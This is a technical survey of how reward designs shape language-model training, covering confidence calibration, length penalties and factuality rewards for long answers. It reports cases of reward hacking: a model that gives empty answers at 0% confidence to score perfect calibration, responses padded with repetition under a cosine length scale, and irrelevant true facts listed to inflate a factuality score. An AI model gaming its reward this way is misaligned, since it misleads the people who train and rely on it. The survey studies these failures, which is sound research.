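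They also compared RLCR with a model trained on a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. That model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. The comparison puts the three-value scale at a disadvantage, because the model couldn't abstain in the test and had to state its confidence as a number, which it had never learned to do. The result does support the narrower point that learning to answer only when confidence is above 50% doesn't teach a model to tell 60% from 90%.

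Wu and colleagues found similar gains in mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On AIME 2024, replacing a binary reward with the averaged reward lowered their calibration measure, a smoothed version of the one above, from 0.22 to 0.03 and raised accuracy from 71% to 76%. On 100 harder problems, the small model had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5, although it solved only 40% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 68%.

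They then tested the model on the obscure facts of SimpleQA, where training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. They concluded that calibration transfers even where the model lacks knowledge. Some of the ability to rank answers did transfer, but the model's stated confidence was far too high. It got 6% of the questions right with a calibration error of 0.46, so it must typically have claimed about a 50% chance of being right.

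Wu and colleagues also tested a source of confidence that requires no change to the reward. When the reward is binary, the prediction from PPO's second network estimates the chance that the answer is right. On the 100 hard problems, its calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the stated confidence. A binary reward therefore doesn't rule out good confidence estimates if the developer takes them from somewhere other than the model's own words. On SimpleQA, however, the network's error was 0.67.

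A fixed penalty may still work better for a user with a very strict threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues' confidence model fell behind their fixed-penalty models as lambda rose, perhaps partly because an even average over thresholds gives little weight to any one of them.

### What a correct answer has to earn

The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could then score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% than by giving its best answer. If its best answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model reports 30% confidence, the average squared error is 0.21. The deliberately wrong answer has a squared error of zero.

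Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers and gave them 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and confidence, not the answer, accuracy was 62%.

Adding a reward of 1 for correctness solves this for the Brier score but not for every proper rule. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalties, so a fixed bonus can fail to outweigh them. With natural logarithms and a bonus of 1, the average reward for an honest model is

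q + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)

which is below zero until q reaches about 65%. On any harder question, an ideal agent would rather write a certain error and report 0%. Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test this, in which a model predicts the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. Under the logarithmic score the model nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Under the Brier version it predicted 34% of draws correctly. On HotpotQA, though, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy without any such collapse, so an incentive to cheat doesn't guarantee that training will find the cheat. (Wu and colleagues' logarithmic reward avoids the problem by capping the most extreme confidences.)

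Che and colleagues, who had found that training with an abstain option can drift towards refusing everything, recommend a composite score with a larger weight on correctness. Apart from a constant, it is

alpha × y − (y − c)²

At a stated confidence of c, a right answer gets alpha − 1 + 2c more reward than a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Gap with alpha = 0 (Brier alone) | Gap with alpha = 1 (RLCR) | Gap with alpha = 2 |
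|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The negative entries are cases where the model earns more by being wrong than by being right. With alpha at 1, being right earns more at any confidence above 0%, but only slightly more when confidence is low. At 0% the gap is zero, so a model that has stopped expecting to succeed has no incentive to try. Any alpha above 1 keeps the gap positive at every confidence level. The model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly, because the correctness reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence c.

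In the averaging argument, the extra correctness reward represents users whose threshold is 0, meaning they want to see every answer. With alpha at 2, these users get a third of the total weight. The argument for the extra reward is theoretical so far. Damani and colleagues trained with a weight of 1 without losing accuracy, and Che and colleagues don't report a model trained with a weight of 1 for comparison.

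Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on short factual questions with alpha set to 2. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22, with similar results in three runs. When the threshold was applied to its confidence, its coverage rose from 47% to about 80%. Its initial coverage was low even on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time, which they attribute to how they read out the confidence. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05, in a single run.

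The confidence in these experiments came from a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activity after the model read the question, not from a number the model wrote. The results therefore show that a model can learn good answers and a good confidence estimate together under the composite score, but not that it can put the estimate into words.

Che and colleagues also warn against giving a range of confidences the same score. A developer might do this for all confidences below 80% if they plan to discard those answers and see no point in distinguishing 20% from 60%. In the simulations, the learned confidence then moved to the threshold, because nothing in the flat region pushed it towards the true value. The score needs to vary with confidence across the whole range, including the parts that no user will look at.

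A grader's mistakes do less lasting damage when the reward scores stated confidence than when it penalizes errors. If the grader recognizes only 80% of correct answers, the model does best by reporting 80% of the true probability that its answer is correct. Its stated confidence is then too low, but the developer can measure the shortfall on a hand-checked sample and correct it after training. By contrast, a model that has learned to abstain because of the same grader needs retraining.

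### Overconfidence from GRPO's division

Even with a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can push the model towards false certainty. Suppose all the responses in a GRPO group give the same answer, which has a 70% chance of being right, so they are either all right or all wrong. Half of them state 70% confidence and the other half state 90%.

| Outcome | Chance | Advantage of stating 90%, mean subtracted | Advantage of stating 90%, after division |
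|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | +0.04 | +1 |
| Wrong | 30% | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Subtracting only the mean leaves the penalty for overconfidence in a wrong answer four times as large as the gain for overconfidence in a right one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two equal. The 90% report then has the higher average advantage because the answer is usually right, and a 99% report would beat it for the same reason.

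Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed this effect in training. They gave a minimal model 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with its own hidden probability of "yes", and rewarded its forecasts with the logarithmic score. With ordinary GRPO, the model ended up forecasting 1% for every category below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division.

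They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a particular gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using results from a large laboratory screen. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was the same to within a point, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Pushing a forecast towards 0 or 100% doesn't change which side of 50% it falls on.

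Their training runs all used the logarithmic score. For the Brier score, they calculated the advantages without training a model and found the same bias. Dropping the division is an easy remedy in any case. Damani and colleagues had already dropped it, and so did He and colleagues, though for a different reason. Che and colleagues trained their language models with a method that compares each response with the average of the others and doesn't divide.

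### Confidence in the answer or readiness to stand by it

Scoring stated confidence makes sense only if a model can learn to state a number that reflects its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives some reason for doubt. He had eight released models answer questions and state their confidence. He later showed each model its own answer and had it choose whether to send that answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". He had not told the models about this step when they stated their confidence.

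Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no such difference. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

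A model that abstains whenever its confidence is low will produce this pattern even if its confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. A simple classifier reading Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered could predict the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

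This test assumes that token probabilities measure the evidence for an answer well. They do so less well in models that reason at length, where the uncertainty is spread over many steps. In four of the seven comparisons with such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. The models also abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every case, so their willingness to commit to an answer had some relation to its correctness.

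Kumaran's models had not been trained with RLCR or a similar method, so the finding applies to models before such training. The rise in AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA suggests that a proper score can tie the stated number more closely to correctness, though the number could still partly reflect determination. Damani and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether Belva Lockwood was the first woman to argue before the US Supreme Court in November 1880, and then asked the same question with the date changed to 1877. It answered yes both times, with 92% and 96% confidence. RLCR reduces such contradictions. On HotpotQA, the trained model's confidences in competing answers add up to about 100%, as they should, but on unfamiliar subjects they still add up to more.

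## Charging for length

Binary rewards, error penalties and confidence scores give a correct answer the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 50,000. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, therefore have no direct incentive to be brief. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, note that such models can write thousands of tokens in reply to "what is 2 plus 3?". Those tokens cost money and keep the user waiting, so many developers make a correct answer worth less when it is long. Most of the experiments use mathematics, where the user mainly wants the right result. (In a long factual answer, the extra words may be the detail the user asked for.)

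### A price per token

The simplest design deducts a fixed amount, g, for each token of a correct answer. A correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − gL, and a wrong answer of any length earns 0.

Suppose a model can solve a problem in 4,000 tokens with an 80% chance of being right, or in 1,000 tokens with a 74% chance. The average rewards are

long: 0.80 × (1 − 4,000g) = 0.80 − 3,200g

short: 0.74 × (1 − 1,000g) = 0.74 − 740g

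The short answer is better when 2,460g exceeds 0.06, or when g is above about 0.000024. At that threshold, a correct long answer earns about 0.90 and a correct short one about 0.98. The first reward is 92.5% of the second, the same ratio as 74% to 80%.

Now suppose the model can also guess after 100 tokens, with a 30% chance of being right.

| Price per token | Average reward, 4,000 tokens (80% right) | 1,000 tokens (74% right) | 100 tokens (30% right) | Accuracy of the best choice |
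|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 80% |
| 0.00005 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 0.0003 | −0.16 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 74% |
| 0.0007 | −1.44 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 30% |

The guess becomes the best choice when the length penalty reaches about 0.00062. As the penalty rises, accuracy would stay at 74% over a 25-fold range and then fall by more than half. The safe range depends on how short a good answer can be, which differs between problems and changes as the model improves.

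### A fixed price and an adjustable one

Su and Cardie penalize length in wrong answers as well, so the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus a coefficient times the length. In the example above, this lowers the break-even coefficient from 0.000024 to 0.00002. They used GRPO to train DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 40,000 competition problems. With a fixed coefficient, responses at first became shorter while accuracy held up fairly well, but around step 100 both length and accuracy dropped sharply.

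Their alternative changes the price after every training step:

new price = old price + rate × (current accuracy − reference accuracy)

The length penalty rises while the model's accuracy is above the reference and falls while it is below, but the penalty can't go below zero. Su and Cardie set both the starting penalty and the rate to 0.001. They used 0.62 as the reference, which was the starting model's accuracy on the first batch of training questions.

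The length penalty rose for about 50 steps, fell to zero by about step 100 and then stayed close to zero. Responses to the training problems shrank from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000. They stayed short even though the reward was close to binary for most of the 420 training steps. On the test sets, the trained model used less than half as many tokens as before and lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy, so much of the original length was evidently not needed.

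The adjustable length penalty avoids collapse only if its settings are reasonable. When Su and Cardie lowered the reference to 0.5, the penalty rose until about step 120 and then fell too slowly, and the model collapsed into very short, poor answers. A rate of 0.0001 led to a similar collapse. With a reference of 0.7, the penalty reached zero within ten steps and the responses stayed fairly long. The reference came from a single batch of 64 questions, so it could easily have been several points off.

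### How accuracy collapses

A penalty of 0.001 per token is very high. Under Su and Cardie's reward, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens earns −4, while an empty response or a quick "I don't know" earns about 0. An ideal agent would never write more than 1,000 tokens, because even an answer certain to be correct would then earn less than 0.

Training doesn't reach that point immediately, because the algorithm can only select among responses the model already produces. At first it favours responses with less repetition and needless checking, with little loss of accuracy. But a fixed length penalty keeps rewarding the model for removing tokens even when those left are mostly useful reasoning.

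When the length penalty applies only to correct answers, it also narrows the gap in reward between correct and wrong answers. At a penalty of 0.0003 per token, a correct answer of 3,333 tokens gets a reward of about 0, the same as a wrong one. If every successful attempt at a hard problem takes 4,000 tokens, each success gets −0.2 and each failure gets 0, so GRPO makes the successful attempts less likely, and the model learns to give wrong answers to the problems that need the most reasoning.

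Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, blame this narrowing for sudden losses of accuracy under heavy charges. They propose adding a bonus for short correct answers instead of deducting from long ones. For example, correct answers might earn 1 to 1.4 instead of 0.6 to 1. Both ranges span 0.4, but the longest correct answer now earns 1 more than a wrong answer instead of 0.6 more. To shorten its answer, an ideal agent would give up at most 29% of its chance of being right under the bonus, compared with 40% under the deduction.

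Even a small length penalty can cause trouble in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. He and colleagues showed that when a group contains only two different rewards, this division erases the size of the gap between them. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are correct, with four earning 0.99 and four slightly longer ones earning 0.98. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four responses had been right and four wrong. Ling and colleagues found that with GRPO, responses shortened very quickly while the training neglected accuracy, so they switched to RLOO, which omits the division.

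### A lighter charge on long answers

A fixed price per token weighs most heavily on hard problems, since these usually need longer answers. Ling and colleagues reverse this with what they call the Powered Length Penalty. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer of L tokens earns

1 + alpha / √L

where alpha sets the size of the bonus for brevity. (The general formula allows powers other than the square root.) With alpha at 4, a correct answer earns 1.4 at 100 tokens, 1.2 at 400 and 1.04 at 10,000.

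The table shows the drop in the probability of being right that an ideal agent would accept to cut an answer to a quarter of its length. The fixed length penalty is 0.0000244, the break-even value from the earlier example.

| Change in length | Given up under the fixed price | Given up under the Powered Length Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 100 tokens | 0.7% | 14% |
| 4,000 to 1,000 tokens | 7.5% | 5.6% |
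| 16,000 to 4,000 tokens | 32% | 3.0% |

The formula uses length as a proxy for difficulty. This works if long answers come from hard problems, but a model that gives a needlessly long answer to an easy problem gains little from trimming a small part of it.

Ling and colleagues used 3,200 school word problems from GSM8K to train two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that the models had learned by imitating R1's responses. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, when alpha was set to 4.

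| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.6% | 90.1% | 1,629 | 218 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4% | 91.3% | 4,141 | 1,906 |
| AIME 2024 | 54.7% | 55.7% | 12,816 | 9,056 |

Length fell by 87% on the easiest test and 29% on the hardest. The trained model wrote a separate thinking section on 26 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, but on all 30 AIME problems.

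Ling and colleagues wanted this pattern, but their formula may not have produced it. They capped responses at 2,000 tokens in training, so the very light penalty on 10,000-token answers never applied. The model may instead have learned to be brief on questions that resemble school word problems. The bonus doesn't rule out collapse either. Raising alpha from 8 to 10 cut accuracy from 88.5% to 78.9% on MATH-500 and from 50.7% to 42.3% on AIME. For the smaller model, the main results combine runs with different values of alpha, so no single model achieved all of them.

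### A length target in the prompt

A developer can also leave the choice of length to the user, much as some of the earlier methods let the user state a confidence threshold. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to every training problem, with targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their reward is

1 if correct (0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × difference between actual and target length

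A response loses 0.3 if it is 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than its target. In the example with 80% and 74% accuracy, an ideal agent writes the short answer if the target is 1,000 tokens and the long one if it is 4,000. Even after the charge, a correct answer earns exactly 1 more than a wrong answer of the same length.

A drawback is that the model must fill the whole target on easy problems. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore continued training with a second reward that treats the number in the prompt as a maximum. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

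0.5 + alpha × (maximum length − actual length)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A correct answer that just meets the limit earns 0.5. If alpha is again 0.0003, finishing 1,000 tokens early raises the reward to 0.8, while running 1,000 over lowers it to 0.2. The slope gives the algorithm something to learn from when every response is too long. Under a hard cut-off, all of them would earn 0.

They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model that Su and Cardie used. On mathematics, average length came within about 3% of the target, but overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average. The typical error of a single response (the root mean square) was 18%, which longer training reduced to 10%. Outside mathematics, average length missed the target by 20–40%.

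The version with exact length targets was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length targets, while the version with a maximum length matched that model's accuracy. At similar lengths, the small model averaged 47.8% on four mathematics tests and GPT-4o averaged 45.6%. GPT-4o is an older general-purpose model that wasn't trained for long reasoning, so the result mainly shows that a reasoning model can still do well when it has to be brief.

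The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards to train a reasoning model from the Korean company Naver. Training used exact length targets for about 300 steps and then maximum lengths for about 100, with five possible budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

A developer who uses length targets still has to decide how short answers should be by default. Su and Cardie found that, for a given number of tokens, both of Aggarwal and Welleck's models were mostly less accurate than models trained with a fixed length penalty. They attribute this to training for a target length, which puts less pressure on a model to find the shortest adequate answer.

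### Separate values for short and long, right and wrong

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The responses grew until many hit the length limit before finishing, and accuracy then fell, at times to nearly zero. The researchers wanted the model to think longer when that helped, without this uncontrolled growth.

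Their cosine scale has separate rewards for right and wrong answers, and both change with length. With L as the length and M as the limit, the reward is

start + ½ × (end − start) × (1 − cos(πL / M))

The start and end values are 2 and 1 for a correct answer, and −10 and 0 for a wrong one. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. An answer's average reward is above zero only if its probability of being right exceeds the value in the last column.

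| Length as a share of the limit | Correct | Wrong | Chance of being right needed for an average above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 | 83% |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |
| Just under the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 | – |

The scale penalises a long wrong answer less than a short one, even though the user waits longer for it, because the scale has to influence the model before it is clear whether the answer will be right. If the penalty for a wrong answer falls from 10 at the start to almost nothing near the length limit, the model has a strong incentive not to guess early on a hard problem. It can use the extra tokens to check its work or try another approach. On an easy problem, where the model is likely to be right, the falling reward for correct answers favours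 stopping early.

Yeo and colleagues compare this to risk aversion. Responses became shorter when they raised only the rewards for correct answers. This fits the arithmetic, because if a short correct answer earns 10 instead of 2, an immediate answer has a positive average reward above 50% confidence instead of above 83%. When they made the reward for correct answers rise with length, from 0 to 10, responses grew explosively.

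The cosine scale made training more stable than the binary reward and improved results on the tests. But it also rewards length that does no good. Moving from a very short response to one just under the limit lowers the reward for a correct answer by 1 and raises the reward for a wrong answer by 10. If q is the chance of being right and the extra tokens don't change it, the average reward changes by

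10 × (1 − q) − q

which is positive whenever q is below 10/11, or about 91%. Padding therefore pays on any question where the model is less than 91% sure, provided it stops before the limit.

With enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues added a small penalty for tokens in any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. Responses became shorter and test results improved. They observed that the pull towards longer responses was strongest when accuracy was low, which is consistent with the formula.

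*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that a medical model trained with the same kind of scale also wrote gradually longer responses. A developer who mainly wants to reduce costs should probably not reward length in wrong answers.

### The claim that truncation is enough

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have focused too much on the shape of the length penalty, and that accuracy falls mainly because the training algorithm handles the penalty badly. They use the simplest penalty, truncation, which gives 0 to any response longer than 4,000 tokens. A correct answer within the limit earns 1, whatever its length. In the worked example, an ideal agent would therefore keep the 4,000-token answer, which just fits.

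They identify three faults in the usual training and propose a remedy for each.

- **Noisy advantages.** Truncation gives 0 to many responses that might have gone on to succeed. This makes rewards within a group more variable and distorts GRPO's estimates. Liu and colleagues still subtract the group's mean, but divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. On AIME 2024, this improved accuracy by about 3 points at about the same length.
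- **Too little variety.** GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, and ignores tokens that go past the limit. Only about 1% of tokens did, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit kept these words in the update, and the model continued to try different approaches.
- **Groups with nothing to learn from.** At the start, almost half the questions had 16 responses that all earned 0, mostly because they were too long. Later, in about 40% of the groups, all 16 responses were correct. Liu and colleagues discard both kinds of group and draw new questions until the batch is full.

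They applied the full method to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and to a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Minerva and Olympiad are two more sets of difficult test problems.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC | Minerva | Olympiad | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, before | 84.3% | 29.8% | 62.0% | 38.4% | 44.1% | 10,499 |
| Distilled 1.5B, after | 87.0% | 34.4% | 70.5% | 43.6% | 48.3% | 2,466 |
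| Distilled 7B, before | 93.6% | 55.4% | 82.9% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 7,747 |
| Distilled 7B, after | 94.2% | 55.6% | 84.4% | 53.9% | 60.5% | 2,405 |
| Nemotron-8B, before | 95.4% | 66.4% | 88.3% | 52.4% | 64.3% | 5,996 |
| Nemotron-8B, after | 95.0% | 63.5% | 88.5% | 54.3% | 65.6% | 2,735 |

The distilled models became more accurate on every test while using less than a third as many tokens. Liu and colleagues then replaced truncation with other penalties, including a cosine-shaped one and Aggarwal and Welleck's reward for staying under a maximum. With the improved training, each penalty struck a different balance between short responses and accuracy, and none was best at both. Truncation also reduced the computation needed for training, because the model stops generating when it reaches the limit.

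Truncation need not cause the collapse described earlier, even though a correct answer of 4,001 tokens earns no more than a wrong one. A correct answer within the limit still earns a full point more than a wrong one, so training strongly favours such answers as long as the model can sometimes solve the problem in under 4,000 tokens. If a problem can't be solved within the limit, a correct answer earns no extra reward. Few of the test problems seem to have been of that kind, since the 7B model's average response on AIME fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230 with no loss of accuracy.

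Nemotron-8B is the exception. Even with better optimization, training with truncation alone lowered its AIME score by 2.9 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that the public training problems were too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the loss by taking the largest quarter of the changes that training had made to the parameters, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and averaged 3,237 tokens across the tests.

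### Length and correctness in one reward

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, also trace the loss of accuracy to the way GRPO processes rewards, but they conclude that length needs separate treatment. They analyse the reward from the worked example, 1 − gL for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of a group is correct, a correct response of length L has the advantage (before the division)

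(1 − p) − g × (L − p × average length of the correct responses)

Peng and colleagues point out that the formula compares a response's length with only a fraction p of the average correct length. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and both are 4,000 tokens long. Their length is average for a correct response, but the formula compares it with 1,000 tokens and penalizes each response for an excess of 3,000. They call this the dilution of the length baseline, and argue that it penalizes correct answers to hard problems too much.

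The algebra is right, but the effect isn't a stronger preference for brevity. The advantages of two correct responses differ by g times the difference in their lengths, whatever p is. If all the correct responses have the same length, the formula simplifies to

(1 − p) × (1 − gL)

This is the advantage a correct response would have without a length charge, multiplied by the reward it has left after the charge. Dilution is therefore the same effect as the narrowing gap between right and wrong responses. When gL reaches 1, correct responses have no advantage.

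They also object that one length penalty can't suit every problem, since a penalty low enough for hard problems may leave a lot of unnecessary length on easy ones. They therefore calculate two advantages. The first depends only on correctness. The second compares the lengths of the correct responses, and its weight is proportional to the share of the group that is correct. If one response in four is right, length counts a quarter as much as when all are right.

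Peng and colleagues trained two small models on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. DeepScaleR is a version of the distilled model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Distilled 1.5B: accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR-1.5B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 6,612 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
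| RLOO, no length charge | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| GRPO, fixed price per token | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 66.7% | 4,590 | 72.1% | 3,824 |
| Separate advantages | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

Separate advantages did much better than the fixed length penalty. With DeepScaleR, they cut token use by about a quarter compared with RLOO without a length penalty, and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

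Compared with RLOO, the fixed penalty on length lowered scores by 2–3 points on AIME and by 9–10 points on GSM8K, the easiest test, where DeepScaleR's responses shrank to 224 tokens. This doesn't fit the explanation so well, because a penalty that mainly suppressed necessary reasoning on hard problems should lower scores most on AIME. GRPO's division is a likely cause of the larger drop on GSM8K, because on easy questions most groups contain only correct answers, and small differences in length then dominate the update. Since the separate-advantage method uses RLOO, some of its lead over the fixed penalty may come from leaving out the division.

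Peng and colleagues also tried removing each part of their method. When they calculated the length advantage over the whole group, responses on MATH-500 averaged 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248. These longer responses are hard to reconcile with the dilution argument, which implies too much pressure to be short. Giving length the same weight on every question cut accuracy on AIME from 26.5% to 21.9%. That supports giving length less weight on hard problems, though the difference is only between one and two of the 30 problems.

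These experiments partly support Liu and colleagues. Even without their improvements to the training, truncation preserved accuracy much better than a fixed length penalty did. But reinforcement learning with no length penalty raised the distilled model's accuracy by 3.1 points (second row of the table), so some of the gain that Liu and colleagues report for distilled models probably came from the extra training in mathematics. They compare their models with the originals, but a fairer comparison would be with models given the same training and no length limit.

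Peng and colleagues did not test Liu and colleagues' full method. Both groups started from the same distilled 1.5B model, and on MATH problems Liu and colleagues reached 87.0% with 1,652 tokens, while Peng and colleagues reached 86.2% with 3,248. This comparison favours truncation with careful optimization, but Liu and colleagues also used 16 times as many training problems and twice as many responses per question.

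## Long factual answers: paying for detail or for leaving claims out

A short biography, unlike a short mathematical solution, usually leaves something out. A model writing a biography may make thirty separate claims, and it can abstain on any of them by omitting it. The reader sees a shorter answer without an "I don't know" to mark the omission. Any reward for such answers therefore affects length, detail and honesty together.

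To grade a long answer, a language model first splits it into checkable claims. A program then searches for evidence on each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. VeriScore, a common procedure of this kind, searches the web. T is the number of claims in an answer, F is the number that the evidence supports, and F/T is the answer's precision.

### Why precision favours very short answers

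Suppose a model could include five facts about a person, whose chances of being true are 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%. The table compares precision with two scales that add up points for each claim.

| Claims included, surest first | Average precision | True +1, false −1 | True +1, false −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.68 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 91% | 3.28 | 2.56 |
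| 5 | 85% | 3.48 | 1.96 |

Precision is highest when the model states only one fact, because even the second, which is 95% likely to be correct, lowers the average. If each correct claim instead adds one point and each wrong claim subtracts lambda, a claim is worth including when its probability of being correct is above lambda / (1 + lambda). All five facts are worth including when an error loses 1 point, and four are when it loses 3. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *Only Say What You Know* for deciding which steps of a model's reasoning should reach the final answer.

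When the reward is a sum of points, every true claim adds to it, however trivial, so the model can keep raising its reward by listing facts that nobody asked for.

### Length as a result of the weights

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, were early to score the parts of a long answer separately. They paid people to mark the errors in a model's answers and trained three reward models on the marks. One scores the relevance of each part of a sentence, another the facts in each sentence, and a third the completeness of the whole answer. The developer sets the weights of these learned scores by hand.

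In an illustration from the paper, a relevant sentence earns 0.3, plus 0.5 if it is true or minus 0.5 if it is false. If p is the chance that it is true, its average reward is

0.3 + 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.2

so an ideal agent adds any relevant sentence with more than a 20% chance of being true. Doubling the weight on facts changes the average to 2p − 0.7 and raises the threshold to 35%. Fewer sentences are then worth writing, and the answer gets shorter without any explicit charge for length. The completeness reward, which comes once at the end, works in the opposite direction.

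Wu, Hu and colleagues report that different weights led to distinct behaviour, so a developer can adapt the model to different users. Their method also reduced errors in all three categories compared with training on people's overall preferences between answers.

### A weight on detail

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a reward with three terms:

F / (T + 1) + w × log(1 + F) + v × relevance

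The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. Relevance is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The weight w decides whether a short, flawless answer beats a long one with some errors. The rewards below leave out the relevance term.

| Answer | w = 0 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 |
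|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 claims supported | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 40 of 50 claims supported | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 |

The preference reverses when w is about 0.026. Because of the logarithm, the first few supported claims add the most to the detail term. Going from 5 claims to 10 adds five times as much as going from 40 to 45.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that this also rewards length, since an answer with more claims gets a higher reward at the same precision. One correct claim out of one gets 0.5, while fifty out of fifty get 0.98. With w at 0, adding a claim raises the average reward if the claim's chance of being true is above the current F/(T + 1), so how sure the model should be of a claim depends on how good the rest of the answer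 is. After one correct claim, the next needs a better than 50% chance of being true, and after five correct claims, it needs a better than 83% chance.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
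|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (w = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (v = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (w = 0.01, v = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (w = 0.1, v = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Contrary to expectation, the answers did not become very short. Even the precision-only reward increased the number of supported claims, possibly in part because of the 1 in the denominator. But the answers did worse with the judge, because the model had learned another way to raise its reward.

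### True claims that nobody asked for

In an early run, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

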